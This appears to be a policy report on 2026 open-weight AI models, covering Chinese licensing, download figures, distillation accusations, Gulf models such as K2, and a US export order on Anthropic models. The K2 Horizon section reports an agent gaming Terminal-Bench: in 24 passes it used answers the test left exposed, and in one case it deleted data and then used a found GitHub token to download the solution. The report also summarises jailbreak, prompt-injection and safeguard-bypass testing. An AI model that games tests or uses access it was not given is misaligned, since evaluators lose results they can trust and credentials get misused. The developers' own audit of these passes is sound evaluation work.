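In August 2026 Alibaba changed its mind and published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, 95 billion of them active. *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time* (Lv, 2026) attributes the decision to the market share that DeepSeek and others had won with cheap open models. Kimi K3 had come out less than three weeks earlier. In Alibaba's own tests, Qwen3.8-Max scored below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on eight of the eleven coding benchmarks for which Alibaba gave both scores.

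According to Qwen's download page, the free, published model handles only text and always reasons before answering. Alibaba's paid, hosted version also accepts images, can skip the reasoning and comes with built-in tools. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* reports that the published model's licence requires a company that sells access to models or sells an AI work assistant to get a separate licence if its revenue exceeds $50 million in any 12 months. Alibaba released a 27-billion-parameter model at the same time under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows almost any use.

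### Kimi K3 and its claim on hosts' revenue

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. The model can take in about a million tokens at once. Outlook Business reports that Artificial Analysis rated it comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. However, government testers found it much weaker at hacking than the best American models.

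K3 is expensive for a Chinese model and cheap next to its American rivals. The following prices come from Fortune (2026) and, for Qwen, from Lv:

| Model | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | $0.87 |
| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu) | $4.40 |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | about $6 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | $15 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | $50 |

Some American companies were already using Moonshot's models. The coding start-up Cursor used Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent, and the delivery company DoorDash uses Kimi K2.6 for some of its simpler work. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue exceeded $200 million by May. But training is expensive, and hosting companies could sell access to Kimi without paying Moonshot.

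The K3 licence is an attempt to change that. Moonshot AI lets anyone use, alter and sell the model, with two main conditions. One, similar to the rule for earlier Kimi models, is that a commercial product must display the name "Kimi K3" if it has more than 100 million monthly users or earns more than $20 million a month.

The new condition applies to "Model as a Service" businesses, which give customers direct access to a model and meaningful control over its inputs, settings or training data. If such a business and its affiliates have total revenue above $20 million over any 12 months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. A company is not covered if it only builds K3 into a particular product feature or only passes requests to another provider that hosts the model. Internal use is exempt from both conditions, so a bank or ministry can run K3 for its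 own staff for free.

The threshold counts all of a company's revenue, not just its revenue from Kimi. Webster and Xu call it "comically low" and say almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. The licence doesn't set a price. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3*, Moonshot has asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30 percent of their revenue from K3. It has also reportedly signed revenue-sharing deals with smaller platforms. At K3's list price, a 30 percent share would be $4.50 per million output tokens, slightly more than Zhipu's full price for GLM-5.2.

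Moonshot's talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google were at an early stage when the press reported them. The parties had not yet agreed how to count the tokens sold or what data Moonshot would receive, according to Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*. Sharing data is sensitive because many customers choose an American host to keep their data away from a Chinese company.

Alibaba and DeepSeek restricted the use of some of their 2024 models, then moved to very permissive licences in 2025. K3 and Qwen3.8-Max reverse that trend, with the largest models again carrying commercial conditions while smaller ones remain free. An analyst quoted in Herald Business's *Kimi K3 is open-source, but most users will still pay* calls open release a powerful way to distribute a model but an incomplete business model. Willison (2026) gives Moonshot credit for describing K3 as "open weight" rather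 than "open source".

The licence also makes K3 easier to regulate. Courts might not let the US government stop an American company from downloading a public file, but the government has clearer powers to forbid a contract with a Chinese supplier. Webster and Xu therefore argue that Moonshot has exposed itself to American law by asking for revenue. This gives governments leverage over large commercial hosts, but not over someone who runs K3 privately.

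Moonshot could have used the same bargaining power to require hosts to monitor for misuse, but the public licence contains no such requirement. Its only rule about what people may do with the model is that they must obey applicable laws.

### What the Chinese government gains

Official support for openness predates modern language models. Webster traces the phrase "open source and openness" to the New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017, where it referred to shared software and cooperation between industries. The State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025 aims to spread AI through the economy and help developing countries build their own capabilities. It also encourages universities to count open-source contributions alongside publications when assessing academic work.

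Open weights help China become less dependent on American technology, because ministries, banks and the armed forces can use them offline with secret data. Chinese chipmakers can also study the weights and tune their hardware to run popular models well. This could weaken the advantage Nvidia gets from its software, which most AI developers already know. But open weights can't fix the chip shortage. Liang says it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia, and that Chinese production is limited.

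The government also hopes to gain influence in developing countries, and it made access to AI a theme of WAICO, the international organisation it launched in July 2026. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor cited by Cheung and Wang, argues that countries that adopt Chinese models will naturally accept the technical standards and rules that come with them.

Open weights alone seem unlikely to tie a country to China, because the country can download them, retrain them and ignore Chinese rules. Hosting creates a stronger tie. For example, Huawei markets DeepSeek's models within its cloud services in South Africa, where customers would depend on Huawei to keep the service running.

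In a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping called for China to encourage open source and sharing. He also called for AI that is secure and controllable, and ended by urging better measures against loss of control. Some observers took his support for open source as a promise to keep releasing weights, but Webster argues that the government hasn't yet decided how to balance openness with control. By early July, China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models, according to Cheung and Wang.

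Officials may have accepted the risk so far because they think few people can exploit these models. A Zhipu engineer told Cheung and Wang that the only country with enough computing power to threaten China with them is the United States, which already has stronger models of its own. But access is easier than the engineer implied, since a criminal group can rent one suitable server by the hour.

Webster suggests a better reason for official calm. The best Chinese models are roughly six months behind the American ones, so Chinese officials can expect dangerous behaviour to show up first in the United States, which would give them time to block a release. The lag would not help with a danger discovered only after the Chinese weights are out.

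### Whether Beijing directed the releases

Luong's paper, written for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes a state-directed approach to open AI. It cites China's 2017 AI plan, its AI+ plan and a range of subsidies. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, for example, have offered to cut data centres' electricity bills by up to half. Cheaper electricity helps closed developers as much as open ones, so it doesn't explain why companies publish weights. Luong leaves open whether China prefers openness or adopted it because chips were scarce.

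The order of events suggests that the companies acted before the government did. DeepSeek appears to have had little or no direct state support before its success, and Premier Li Qiang invited its founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a high-level meeting only after its V3 model had attracted attention. Interconnects' *On China's open source AI trajectory* (2025) argues that AI was probably a fringe issue for the central government until then. Companies likely chose openness to catch up with American rivals and win users quickly.

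If Beijing had ordered companies to publish their models, it would be hard to explain why several kept their best ones closed. Zhipu is especially good evidence because it came out of Tsinghua University and has state investors, which make it likely to follow official policy closely. It still kept its flagship closed seven years after the 2017 plan, and opened it when a competitor showed that doing so was worthwhile. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, still keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has closed flagships too.

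The government helped create the conditions for these developers by educating engineers, funding research and supporting data centres. Since R1, it has also promoted open models more directly. The city of Beijing set a target of three to five advanced base models by the end of 2025 and encouraged developers to make them open. Some local governments now fund organisations that work with open-source communities.

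The Chinese government's greatest power over open-weight releases is its ability to block them. Webster points out that it could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, and did not. This evidence suggests that companies began releasing open-weight models and the government later adopted the practice as policy. Companies could therefore stop for commercial reasons even if Beijing wanted them to continue.

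### How widely people use Chinese weights

Since nobody can count the copies running on private machines, researchers have to rely on partial signs of use such as downloads.

Chinese developers received 17.1 percent of downloads on Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, and American developers 15.8 percent, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. They cite *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which covers all kinds of models, including image generators, and removes duplicate downloads. Both shares look small partly because the study counts uploads by people with no known affiliation separately. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* gives higher shares from a Hugging Face report, 41 percent for China and 36.5 percent for the United States in the year to February 2026. China's relative lead is similar in both sets of figures, so they probably differ mostly in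 what they include in the total.

The Chinese lead is wider among language models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models and counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese ones by March 2026, compared with 723 million of American ones. Qwen accounts for 942 million of the Chinese total. All the other Chinese developers together had about 210 million, fewer than half as many as Meta's Llama.

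Lambert and Brand count every request for a model's files as a download. An automated software test that fetches a small model a thousand times therefore adds a thousand downloads, while a bank that downloads a large model once and uses it to serve a million customers adds one. This favours small models, and those with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the total. American developers do better among large models than in the overall count. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had roughly 17 to 20 times as many downloads as the benchmark for their size, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 fell well short of theirs.

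More recent figures show Qwen further ahead. Hugging Face counted about 2.05 billion downloads of Qwen in 2026 up to its August report, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. Alibaba's own figure is over 3 billion. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) describes this as a six-month total, but CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) describes it as a cumulative total for all platforms.

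Derivatives are a better sign of serious use, since making one takes some work. By Lambert and Brand's count, which excludes repackaged copies, Chinese models were the base for 10 percent of new derivatives in November 2023 and 70 percent in February 2026. Totals are less certain. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives of Qwen, while Hugging Face found 151,448 on its own site, according to Constellation Research.

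Data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, comes closer to measuring actual use. Chinese models' share of the text that open models processed there rose from 2.8 percent to 72.7 percent in the 14 months to January 2026. These figures cover only the ten most-used open models each month and exclude anyone who runs a model privately or goes directly to a host.

Scientists seem to prefer Chinese models too. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined research papers that used a single family of models, where the choice was probably deliberate. Chinese families made up 60.5 percent of open-weight use in these papers, and Qwen alone made up nearly half. Together, the measures leave little doubt that Chinese developers lead in open weights, but they show much less about the whole AI market because most of them exclude closed models.

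### National models in Singapore and Japan

Governments have also begun to build on Chinese weights. Singapore's national AI programme used Alibaba's Qwen3 for a recent version of Sea-Lion, its family of models for South-East Asian languages. Earlier versions were based on models from Meta and Google. Meinhardt and colleagues expect the choice to bring Alibaba's cloud more customers in the region.

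In Japan, the online retailer Rakuten built Rakuten AI 3.0 on DeepSeek's weights, and the software company Abeja retrained Qwen models to work better in Japanese. Both companies received support from GENIAC, the economy ministry's programme to promote domestic AI development. Neither approach would qualify for South Korea's contest, which requires a team to train every weight itself.

Sea-Lion's history suggests that a programme built on someone else's weights can change supplier. Its developers can reuse their language data and tests with a new base model, although they have to repeat the training. They still depend on others continuing to publish good base models. If Alibaba closes its best models again, Singapore will have to use a smaller Qwen model or switch to another developer's.

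A national programme that builds on Chinese weights also inherits the original developer's choices. Webster notes that Chinese models are released with some political restrictions already trained into them. The programme can try to find and remove these through testing and further training, but it must do so without access to the original training data.

### The charge that Chinese labs copied American models

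In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions or tasks and trains its own model on the answers. The technique is common. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models based on Qwen and Llama, and the American start-up Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. The dispute is about distilling closed American models, whose owners forbid customers to use the outputs to build competing models.

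In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of distilling Claude by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges. After K3 came out, Anthropic and US officials accused Moonshot of training it on the outputs of Claude Fable 5, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. The officials distinguish ordinary distillation from mass extraction, which they regard as theft of intellectual property. US officials have also accused Moonshot of obtaining chips illegally. Moonshot denies both allegations.

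Anthropic's account records are useful evidence because the company can see how many requests each account sends and what those requests contain. But Anthropic can't tell from them how much the answers improved the finished Chinese models, and outsiders can't check the records.

The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that K3 scores close to leading American models on popular benchmarks but well behind them in hacking and mathematics. This gap could suggest that Moonshot copied some abilities without the rest, but it is weak evidence on its own, because a developer that had little computing power and used most of it for coding could end up with the same pattern of scores.

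The timing limits how much Fable 5 could have contributed. Anthropic released it on 9 June, about five weeks before Moonshot launched K3, and withdrew it for part of that time. Moonshot could hardly have trained a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from scratch in those weeks. But it could have used Fable 5's answers in the last stages of training, when developers teach a model to write code and use tools, and when a relatively small number of good examples can make a large difference.

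The Decoder reports that American advocates of open weights increasingly see distillation as legitimate. Nathan Lambert, one of the interviewers in *The Z.ai Playbook*, said that he distils several Chinese models. Chinese developers publish their weights under licences that generally allow this, but Anthropic does not consent to distillation of its models. Using fake accounts to distil them is therefore a clear breach of Anthropic's terms, even if distillation itself is legitimate.

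US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has suggested putting Moonshot on a trade blacklist. Blacklisting could end the company's contracts with American hosts and cost it much of the revenue the K3 licence was meant to bring in. It would not affect copies of K3 that people have already downloaded.

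## The Gulf: Abu Dhabi's Falcon and K2 models, with Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Abu Dhabi released the weights of Falcon 40B in May 2023, a few months before Alibaba published its first Qwen model. For a while, Falcon was among the strongest models anyone could download. Its developer, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), belongs to the emirate's government. A second state-backed institution, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), builds a separate model family, K2, which is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. The K2 developers now publish far more about how they make their models than Alibaba or Moonshot does.

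### Falcon

TII first asked companies for 10 percent of their earnings from Falcon 40B above $1 million, but soon dropped the charge. In September 2023 it released the larger Falcon 180B under a licence that required companies to ask permission before selling hosted access. Moonshot later set a similar condition for Kimi K3.

Since then TII has concentrated on smaller models. The Falcon-H1 family of 2025 goes up to 34 billion parameters, less than a fifth of Falcon 180B's size. Hakim Hacid, a chief researcher at TII, says in Fast Company ME's *The UAE’s big bet on openness is paying off* that the institute cares more about efficiency and adaptability than about scale alone. Falcon models support 18 languages, and TII makes a version for Arabic. In 2024 the government council that oversees TII pledged $300 million to a foundation that supports further work on Falcon.

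Falcon is open-weight rather than fully open. TII published a large extract of the web text used to train the first models, but not the whole training set. Falcon's later licences allow commercial use and add an acceptable use policy, which TII can't enforce on private machines.

### K2 Think and its Chinese base model

The K2 line began in 2024 with a 65-billion-parameter model. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes what its developers call a "360-open" approach. They published the weights, the training code, the logs and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. They also published the training data in the order used for training, so each checkpoint corresponds to a known stretch of text.

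| Release | Date | Parameters | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2 | 2024 | 65 billion | trained from scratch |
| K2 Think | September 2025 | 32 billion | Alibaba's Qwen2.5 |
| K2-V2 | December 2025 | 70 billion | trained from scratch |
| K2 Think V2 | January 2026 | 70 billion | K2-V2 |
| K2 Horizon | September 2026 | 0.9 to 375 billion | trained from scratch |

K2 Think broke with this practice. MBZUAI and Abu Dhabi's leading AI company, G42 (2025), announced it as "fully open source" from the training data onwards. The announcement did not mention that the model was built on Qwen2.5, though the developers disclosed this at the start of their technical paper, *K2-Think* (2025). Alibaba has never published Qwen2.5's training data, so MBZUAI could release only its own additions. South Korea's contest would have disqualified K2 Think, since Naver lost its place there for borrowing only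 the encoders.

The developers also reported that K2 Think matched or beat much larger models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek V3.1. Researchers at ETH Zurich accused the developers of exaggerating, according to the Financial Times' *UAE launches ‘sovereign’ open AI model to counter Chinese rivals*.

### K2 Think V2 and the claim of full sovereignty

MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) then replaced the Chinese base model with its own. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a 70-billion-parameter model that IFM trained from scratch on about 12 trillion tokens. IFM turned it into K2 Think V2 with about 250 steps of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check and learns from the attempts that succeed.

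In MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026), IFM calls the model "100% sovereign" and says it used only data it had curated itself. MBZUAI (2026) makes the same claim in its press release, and the university's president, Eric Xing, told the Financial Times that the model was "top to bottom homemade".

That is accurate for the weights. "Curated" is also a fair description of the data, though IFM's own documents show that some of it came from other companies' models and datasets. An open model from the French company Mistral generated about 950 billion words of questions and answers for K2-V2's first stage of training. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B generated most of the sample answers used to train K2-V2 to follow instructions. For K2 Think V2, IFM added science questions from an Nvidia dataset.

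Some of K2's behaviour, and perhaps some of its mistakes, come from foreign models, though this does not let Mistral, OpenAI or Nvidia switch K2 off. IFM also benefits from foreign companies continuing to release better models that it can learn from.

Artificial Analysis, the testing company behind the Intelligence Index, found that K2 Think V2 performed about as well as comparable open models from Nvidia, OpenAI and Alibaba. The reinforcement learning raised its overall score by 4 points over K2-V2. On questions the model couldn't answer correctly, it guessed 52 percent of the time, down from 89 percent.

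MBZUAI paid Artificial Analysis to assess the model before launch. The company tests every major new model, which limits the room for favouritism, but a reader might discount its chief executive's praise in the launch coverage, where he called K2 Think V2 the most intelligent model at its level of openness. Jasper Dekoninck of ETH Zurich replied that this was a smaller achievement than it sounded, because so few other models are equally open. But he credited MBZUAI with checking its training data for test questions, which had been one of his concerns about the first K2 Think.

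### K2 Horizon

MBZUAI (2026) launched K2 Horizon on 3 September, calling it the largest fully open release in the history of AI. The smallest of its six models is meant to run on a watch. The flagship is a mixture-of-experts model with 375 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. All six are under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has none of the revenue conditions that Moonshot and Alibaba attach to their largest models.

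The announcement said that every model came with its code and training data, but this was not yet true of the flagship. On its download page, IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, the developers wrote that they had released only the final checkpoint and that the data, training code and earlier checkpoints would follow. By November they had released most of this. Their technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), lists 380 checkpoints, 21.6 terabytes of training data, logs of 58 training runs and 17 collections of code.

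IFM compares the flagship with four other open-weight models and places it first or second on most tests of coding and agent work. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, it scored 70.2 percent, compared with 77.9 for Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and 65.2 for MiniMax-M3. It trailed GLM-5.2 by more on research-level physics, scoring 8.6 against 20.9.

IFM's comparison makes K2 look stronger by leaving out Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, which Moonshot and Alibaba had published before K2 Horizon appeared. IFM did compare its 32-billion-parameter model with Alibaba's free Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 79.8 on Terminal-Bench. By IFM's own figures, that 27-billion-parameter Chinese model beat the 375-billion-parameter K2 flagship on Terminal-Bench and on five of the eight other benchmarks for which both have scores. The K2 flagship did better on factual recall, physics and indicating when it lacked an answer.

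Artificial Analysis gave the flagship 31 on its Intelligence Index, against a median of 18 for large open-weight models (*Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B*). The company doesn't state which version of the index it used, so the score can't safely be compared with the Korean scores.

IFM also checked whether its model had cheated on Terminal-Bench. It had an OpenAI model review all 712 attempts, of which 500 had passed. The OpenAI model flagged 24 of the passes for exploiting something the test's creators had left exposed, such as an answer in a setup file. In one case, the K2 agent accidentally deleted the data it was supposed to recover, found an access token for the code-sharing site GitHub, and used it to download the benchmark's published solution. Counting the 24 as failures lowers the score from 70.2 to 66.9. Few developers publish such corrections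 to their own results. The corrected score is harder to compare with rivals' scores, though, because IFM didn't audit those in the same way.

### What an outsider can check

Open weights alone rarely show why a model behaves as it does, because the explanation often lies in the data.

IFM's study of its own agent shows what the extra material makes possible. Partway through training, the flagship responded to a frozen terminal by sending the same interrupt command repeatedly, in loops that affected 12.9 percent of attempts. The final version had learned to wait. The developers compared checkpoints and found that the loops disappeared during the last stage, when the model trained on demonstrations. They then looked to the training data for an explanation. In the demonstrations, the agent waited in 70 percent of the turns where the screen hadn't changed, compared with none of 446 such turns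 in the terminal examples from an earlier stage. Others can check this explanation by examining the same checkpoints.

Full training records can also settle disputes about where a model came from. Upstage disclosed its logs and checkpoints only after a rival accused it of copying, whereas K2's are public from the start. A sceptic can restart K2's training from one checkpoint, using the data IFM says came next, and see whether the result resembles the following checkpoint.

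Safety researchers can search K2's training text for dangerous biology or for the questions in a safety test, which nobody outside Alibaba can do with Qwen. They can also remove a category of text, train again and measure what knowledge the new model lacks. K2 Horizon suits such experiments because IFM trained four of its six models on the same 22 trillion tokens. For two pairs of these models, IFM also used identical batches in the same order, so differences within a pair must come from the models' designs.

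The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. K2-V2 took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, assuming six operations per parameter per token. A thousand of Nvidia's H200 chips, running at 40 percent of their rated speed, would need about five months to do this. The K2 Horizon flagship took roughly half as much computation because so few of its parameters are active, but even that is more than most universities can manage. Outsiders will therefore check parts of the process or repeat it with the smaller models.

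The record also has gaps. IFM's published datasets cover the first and longest stage of training. For much of the later data, the technical report directs readers to the programs that generated it, and rerunning them would produce similar but not identical text.

Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index* awards up to 18 points, six for how freely people can use a model and twelve for what the developer discloses about how it was made. K2 Think V2 scores 16, or 89 out of 100, the same as Switzerland's Apertus and Ai2's Olmo 3. It loses two points only because users of the training data must credit the source. OpenAI's closed GPT-5 nano scores 6 out of 100.

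### Safety testing of the K2 models

MBZUAI published safety results alongside K2 Think V2. The model gave safe responses to about 98 percent of test requests involving violence, crime or similar content, and refused 89.5 percent of requests to write software exploits. It scored 83 percent on privacy and physical safety, where MBZUAI rated the risk as "Critical". MBZUAI still released the weights, saying there was room for improvement. A developer with a firm release rule would have had to explain why it released them.

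IFM tested the K2 Horizon models as chatbots and as agents. The flagship chatbot refused 97.6 percent of plainly harmful requests. It had the same overall score as K2-V2. It turned away fewer harmless questions but was worse at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals).

The agent results are much worse. IFM gave the flagship and three Chinese models the same 254 malicious tasks and 57 harmless ones in sealed-off computers. Forty of the malicious tasks used prompt injection, in which the user's request was innocent but a harmful instruction was hidden in a web page or file the agent would read.

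| Model | Malicious tasks with no usable help (%) | Prompt injections with no usable help (%) | Harmless tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Horizon 375B | 58.3 | 37.5 | 86.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 71.6 | 55.0 | 77.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.4 | 40.0 | 89.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.7 | 40.0 | 86.0 |

K2's developers call the weakness shallow safety. The model recognises the vocabulary of an attack but often misses a harmful action described in ordinary terms. It fully refused 84 percent of explicitly worded requests for general malicious use, but only 23 percent of requests to run malicious code. The larger K2 models were little better than the smaller ones, which suggests that the cause is IFM's training methods rather than model size.

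The developers conclude that their results don't support letting any K2 Horizon model work unattended or with broad powers. They published this in November, two months after MBZUAI launched the flagship as "enterprise-ready" for agent work.

IFM also tested against the wrong attacker. For the chatbot, it assumed someone with only ordinary chat access, which is reasonable for a closed service. But anyone who downloads K2 can retrain it to remove the refusals, or start from a published checkpoint that predates most of the safety training. IFM excluded chemical, biological and nuclear risks from the evaluation. Its safety chapter advises people who deploy the models, but sets no capability level at which IFM would withhold the weights. As with Korea's models, the weights of stronger models are already public.

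IFM's evaluation included tests specific to the Emirates. The flagship refused 99.5 percent of harmful requests about the country's government bodies, royal family and infrastructure. On leading questions about controversial Emirati subjects, it declined to answer 12 percent and gave a fully neutral answer to 71 percent. Another test used a private collection of facts about the country's leadership, so outsiders can't repeat it. A foreign government that builds on K2 would inherit whatever IFM has taught the model about the Emirates, much as one that builds on Qwen inherits Chinese political restrictions, but it would have a better chance of finding the relevant text.

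### ALLaM and Fanar

Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority started ALLaM, which passed in 2025 to Humain, a company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. A version with 7 billion parameters is open-weight. In August 2025 Humain launched an Arabic chatbot using a 34-billion-parameter version, and it offered that version only as a service.

Fanar comes from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, which trained one model of 7 billion parameters from scratch and made another, of 9 billion, by further training Google's Gemma 2. The institute published the weights of the 9-billion-parameter model. It has also published FanarGuard, a separate filter that rates answers in Arabic and English for safety and cultural fit.

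Neither Saudi Arabia nor Qatar released its training data as IFM does. Their models are far smaller than K2 Horizon's flagship, and their programmes focus more narrowly on Arabic.

### Why Gulf states pay for open models

One motive for building these models is to handle Arabic better. A general model may handle the language poorly, partly because of its tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces the model reads. A tokenizer designed around English breaks Arabic words into many fragments, which makes Arabic slower and more expensive to process. IFM designed K2-V2's tokenizer to be efficient in both English and Arabic.

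The need for models that work in Arabic is a better explanation for Falcon Arabic, ALLaM and Fanar than for K2. K2-V2's training sources contain 203 billion words of Arabic, only about 3 percent of the total before IFM repeated the better material. IFM's main benchmarks for K2 Horizon cover coding, mathematics, science and office work.

Influence is a more likely motive for K2. Fast Company ME describes the country's open models as a tool of soft power. MBZUAI has also helped build models for Hindi and Kazakh, which serve people well outside the Gulf. A reputation for good research helps with recruitment too. IFM has offices in Paris and Silicon Valley as well as Abu Dhabi, so it can hire people who wouldn't move to the Emirates.

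Xing presents K2 as a third option for those who can't rely on closed American models and distrust Chinese ones. He told the Financial Times that the West had no answer to Chinese open-weight models and that K2 was "filling that void". He also argued that it is risky to use weights when nobody knows how the developer produced them. K2's full openness addresses that concern better than anything Alibaba or Moonshot offers. But the best Chinese models are still more capable, and Nvidia and Amazon now publish American alternatives.

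Abu Dhabi isn't relying on its own models alone. It is also spending heavily on data centres, including a huge cluster for OpenAI's Stargate project, and its state-backed fund MGX owns part of OpenAI. Free models could help fill those data centres with paying customers, as Alibaba hopes Qwen will do for its cloud, but this is an inference, since MBZUAI doesn't give it as a reason. There is little sign of revenue so far. Artificial Analysis lists the price of using the K2 Horizon flagship as zero.

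### American chips and their conditions

IFM trained K2 Horizon on Nvidia H200s and stored backup checkpoints with Amazon. K2 Think V2 used American cloud services and fewer than 2,000 H200s, according to the Financial Times. The American chipmaker Cerebras was a partner in both K2 Think releases. K2 is sovereign in the sense that no foreign company owns the model or can withdraw it, but Abu Dhabi could not have built it without American suppliers.

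Since 2023, American companies have needed a licence to export their most advanced AI chips to the Gulf. The US government has used this power to draw the region away from China. G42 sold its Chinese investments and agreed to remove Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024.

The Trump administration offered far more chips in return for further commitments. In May 2025 it announced a partnership with the UAE under which, according to press reports, the country could import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. About a fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. The UAE promised to invest in data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home, and to tighten its rules against diverting chips to other countries.

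Approvals came more slowly than the announcement suggested. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met strict security and reporting requirements. Microsoft disclosed that it had separate licences to ship chips to its data centres in the UAE. Qatar and the UAE have since joined Pax Silica, the US-led supply chain grouping.

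G42's authorisation alone covers more than seventeen times as many chips as K2 Think V2 needed, and each GB300 is faster than an H200. Training open models is therefore only a small part of the Gulf's demand. The rest is mostly for running models and renting out computing power, which require a steady supply of new chips and leave a country with more to lose if Washington refuses a licence.

The conditions are meant to keep China from getting American chips or remote access to them. They don't restrict what Gulf developers make with the chips and then give away. Anyone, including a laboratory in Beijing, can download K2 Horizon's weights, data and training code. The best Chinese developers have little to learn from the weights, since their own models are stronger. They may find the training code more useful, because IFM wrote it for large clusters of Nvidia chips and tested it on its own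 clusters.

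## The June 2026 US order on Anthropic's models, and US law on model weights

The US Commerce Department had used export law to control AI chips for years before it used it to control access to a particular model. On 12 June 2026 it told Anthropic to stop foreigners using its two newest models without a licence. The order lasted less than three weeks, but it showed how quickly the US government can withdraw a closed model worldwide. The same law gives it very little control over weights that are already public.

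### The order and its reversal

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations that use it to find and fix software flaws.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, soon found a way round part of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets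 out Sacks's account alongside Anthropic's.

The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, whether in Seoul or in Anthropic's own offices. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut both models down for all customers that night, while its older models kept working.

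Sacks said the bypass gave users a working cyber weapon. Anthropic replied, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the flaws were minor and already known. It later gave the exploit task to eight other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and all eight completed it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government published no evidence against it.

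On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, and for their foreign staff. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on the same day to a short list of government-approved partners.

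Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to screen requests. It blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about jailbreaks and computing power for joint research.

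### How an "is informed" letter works

BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, normally works from published lists of goods, buyers and uses that need a licence. It can also require one company to get a licence for a particular kind of transaction by sending it an "is informed" letter, usually in confidence. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule would need. BIS has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

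Lutnick cited two legal provisions. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

Lawyers doubted that either provision could support so broad an order. The first concerns the military intelligence services of named countries, but the letter also covered a Canadian lawyer checking a contract. The second comes with a process of consultation between agencies and public notice. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process.

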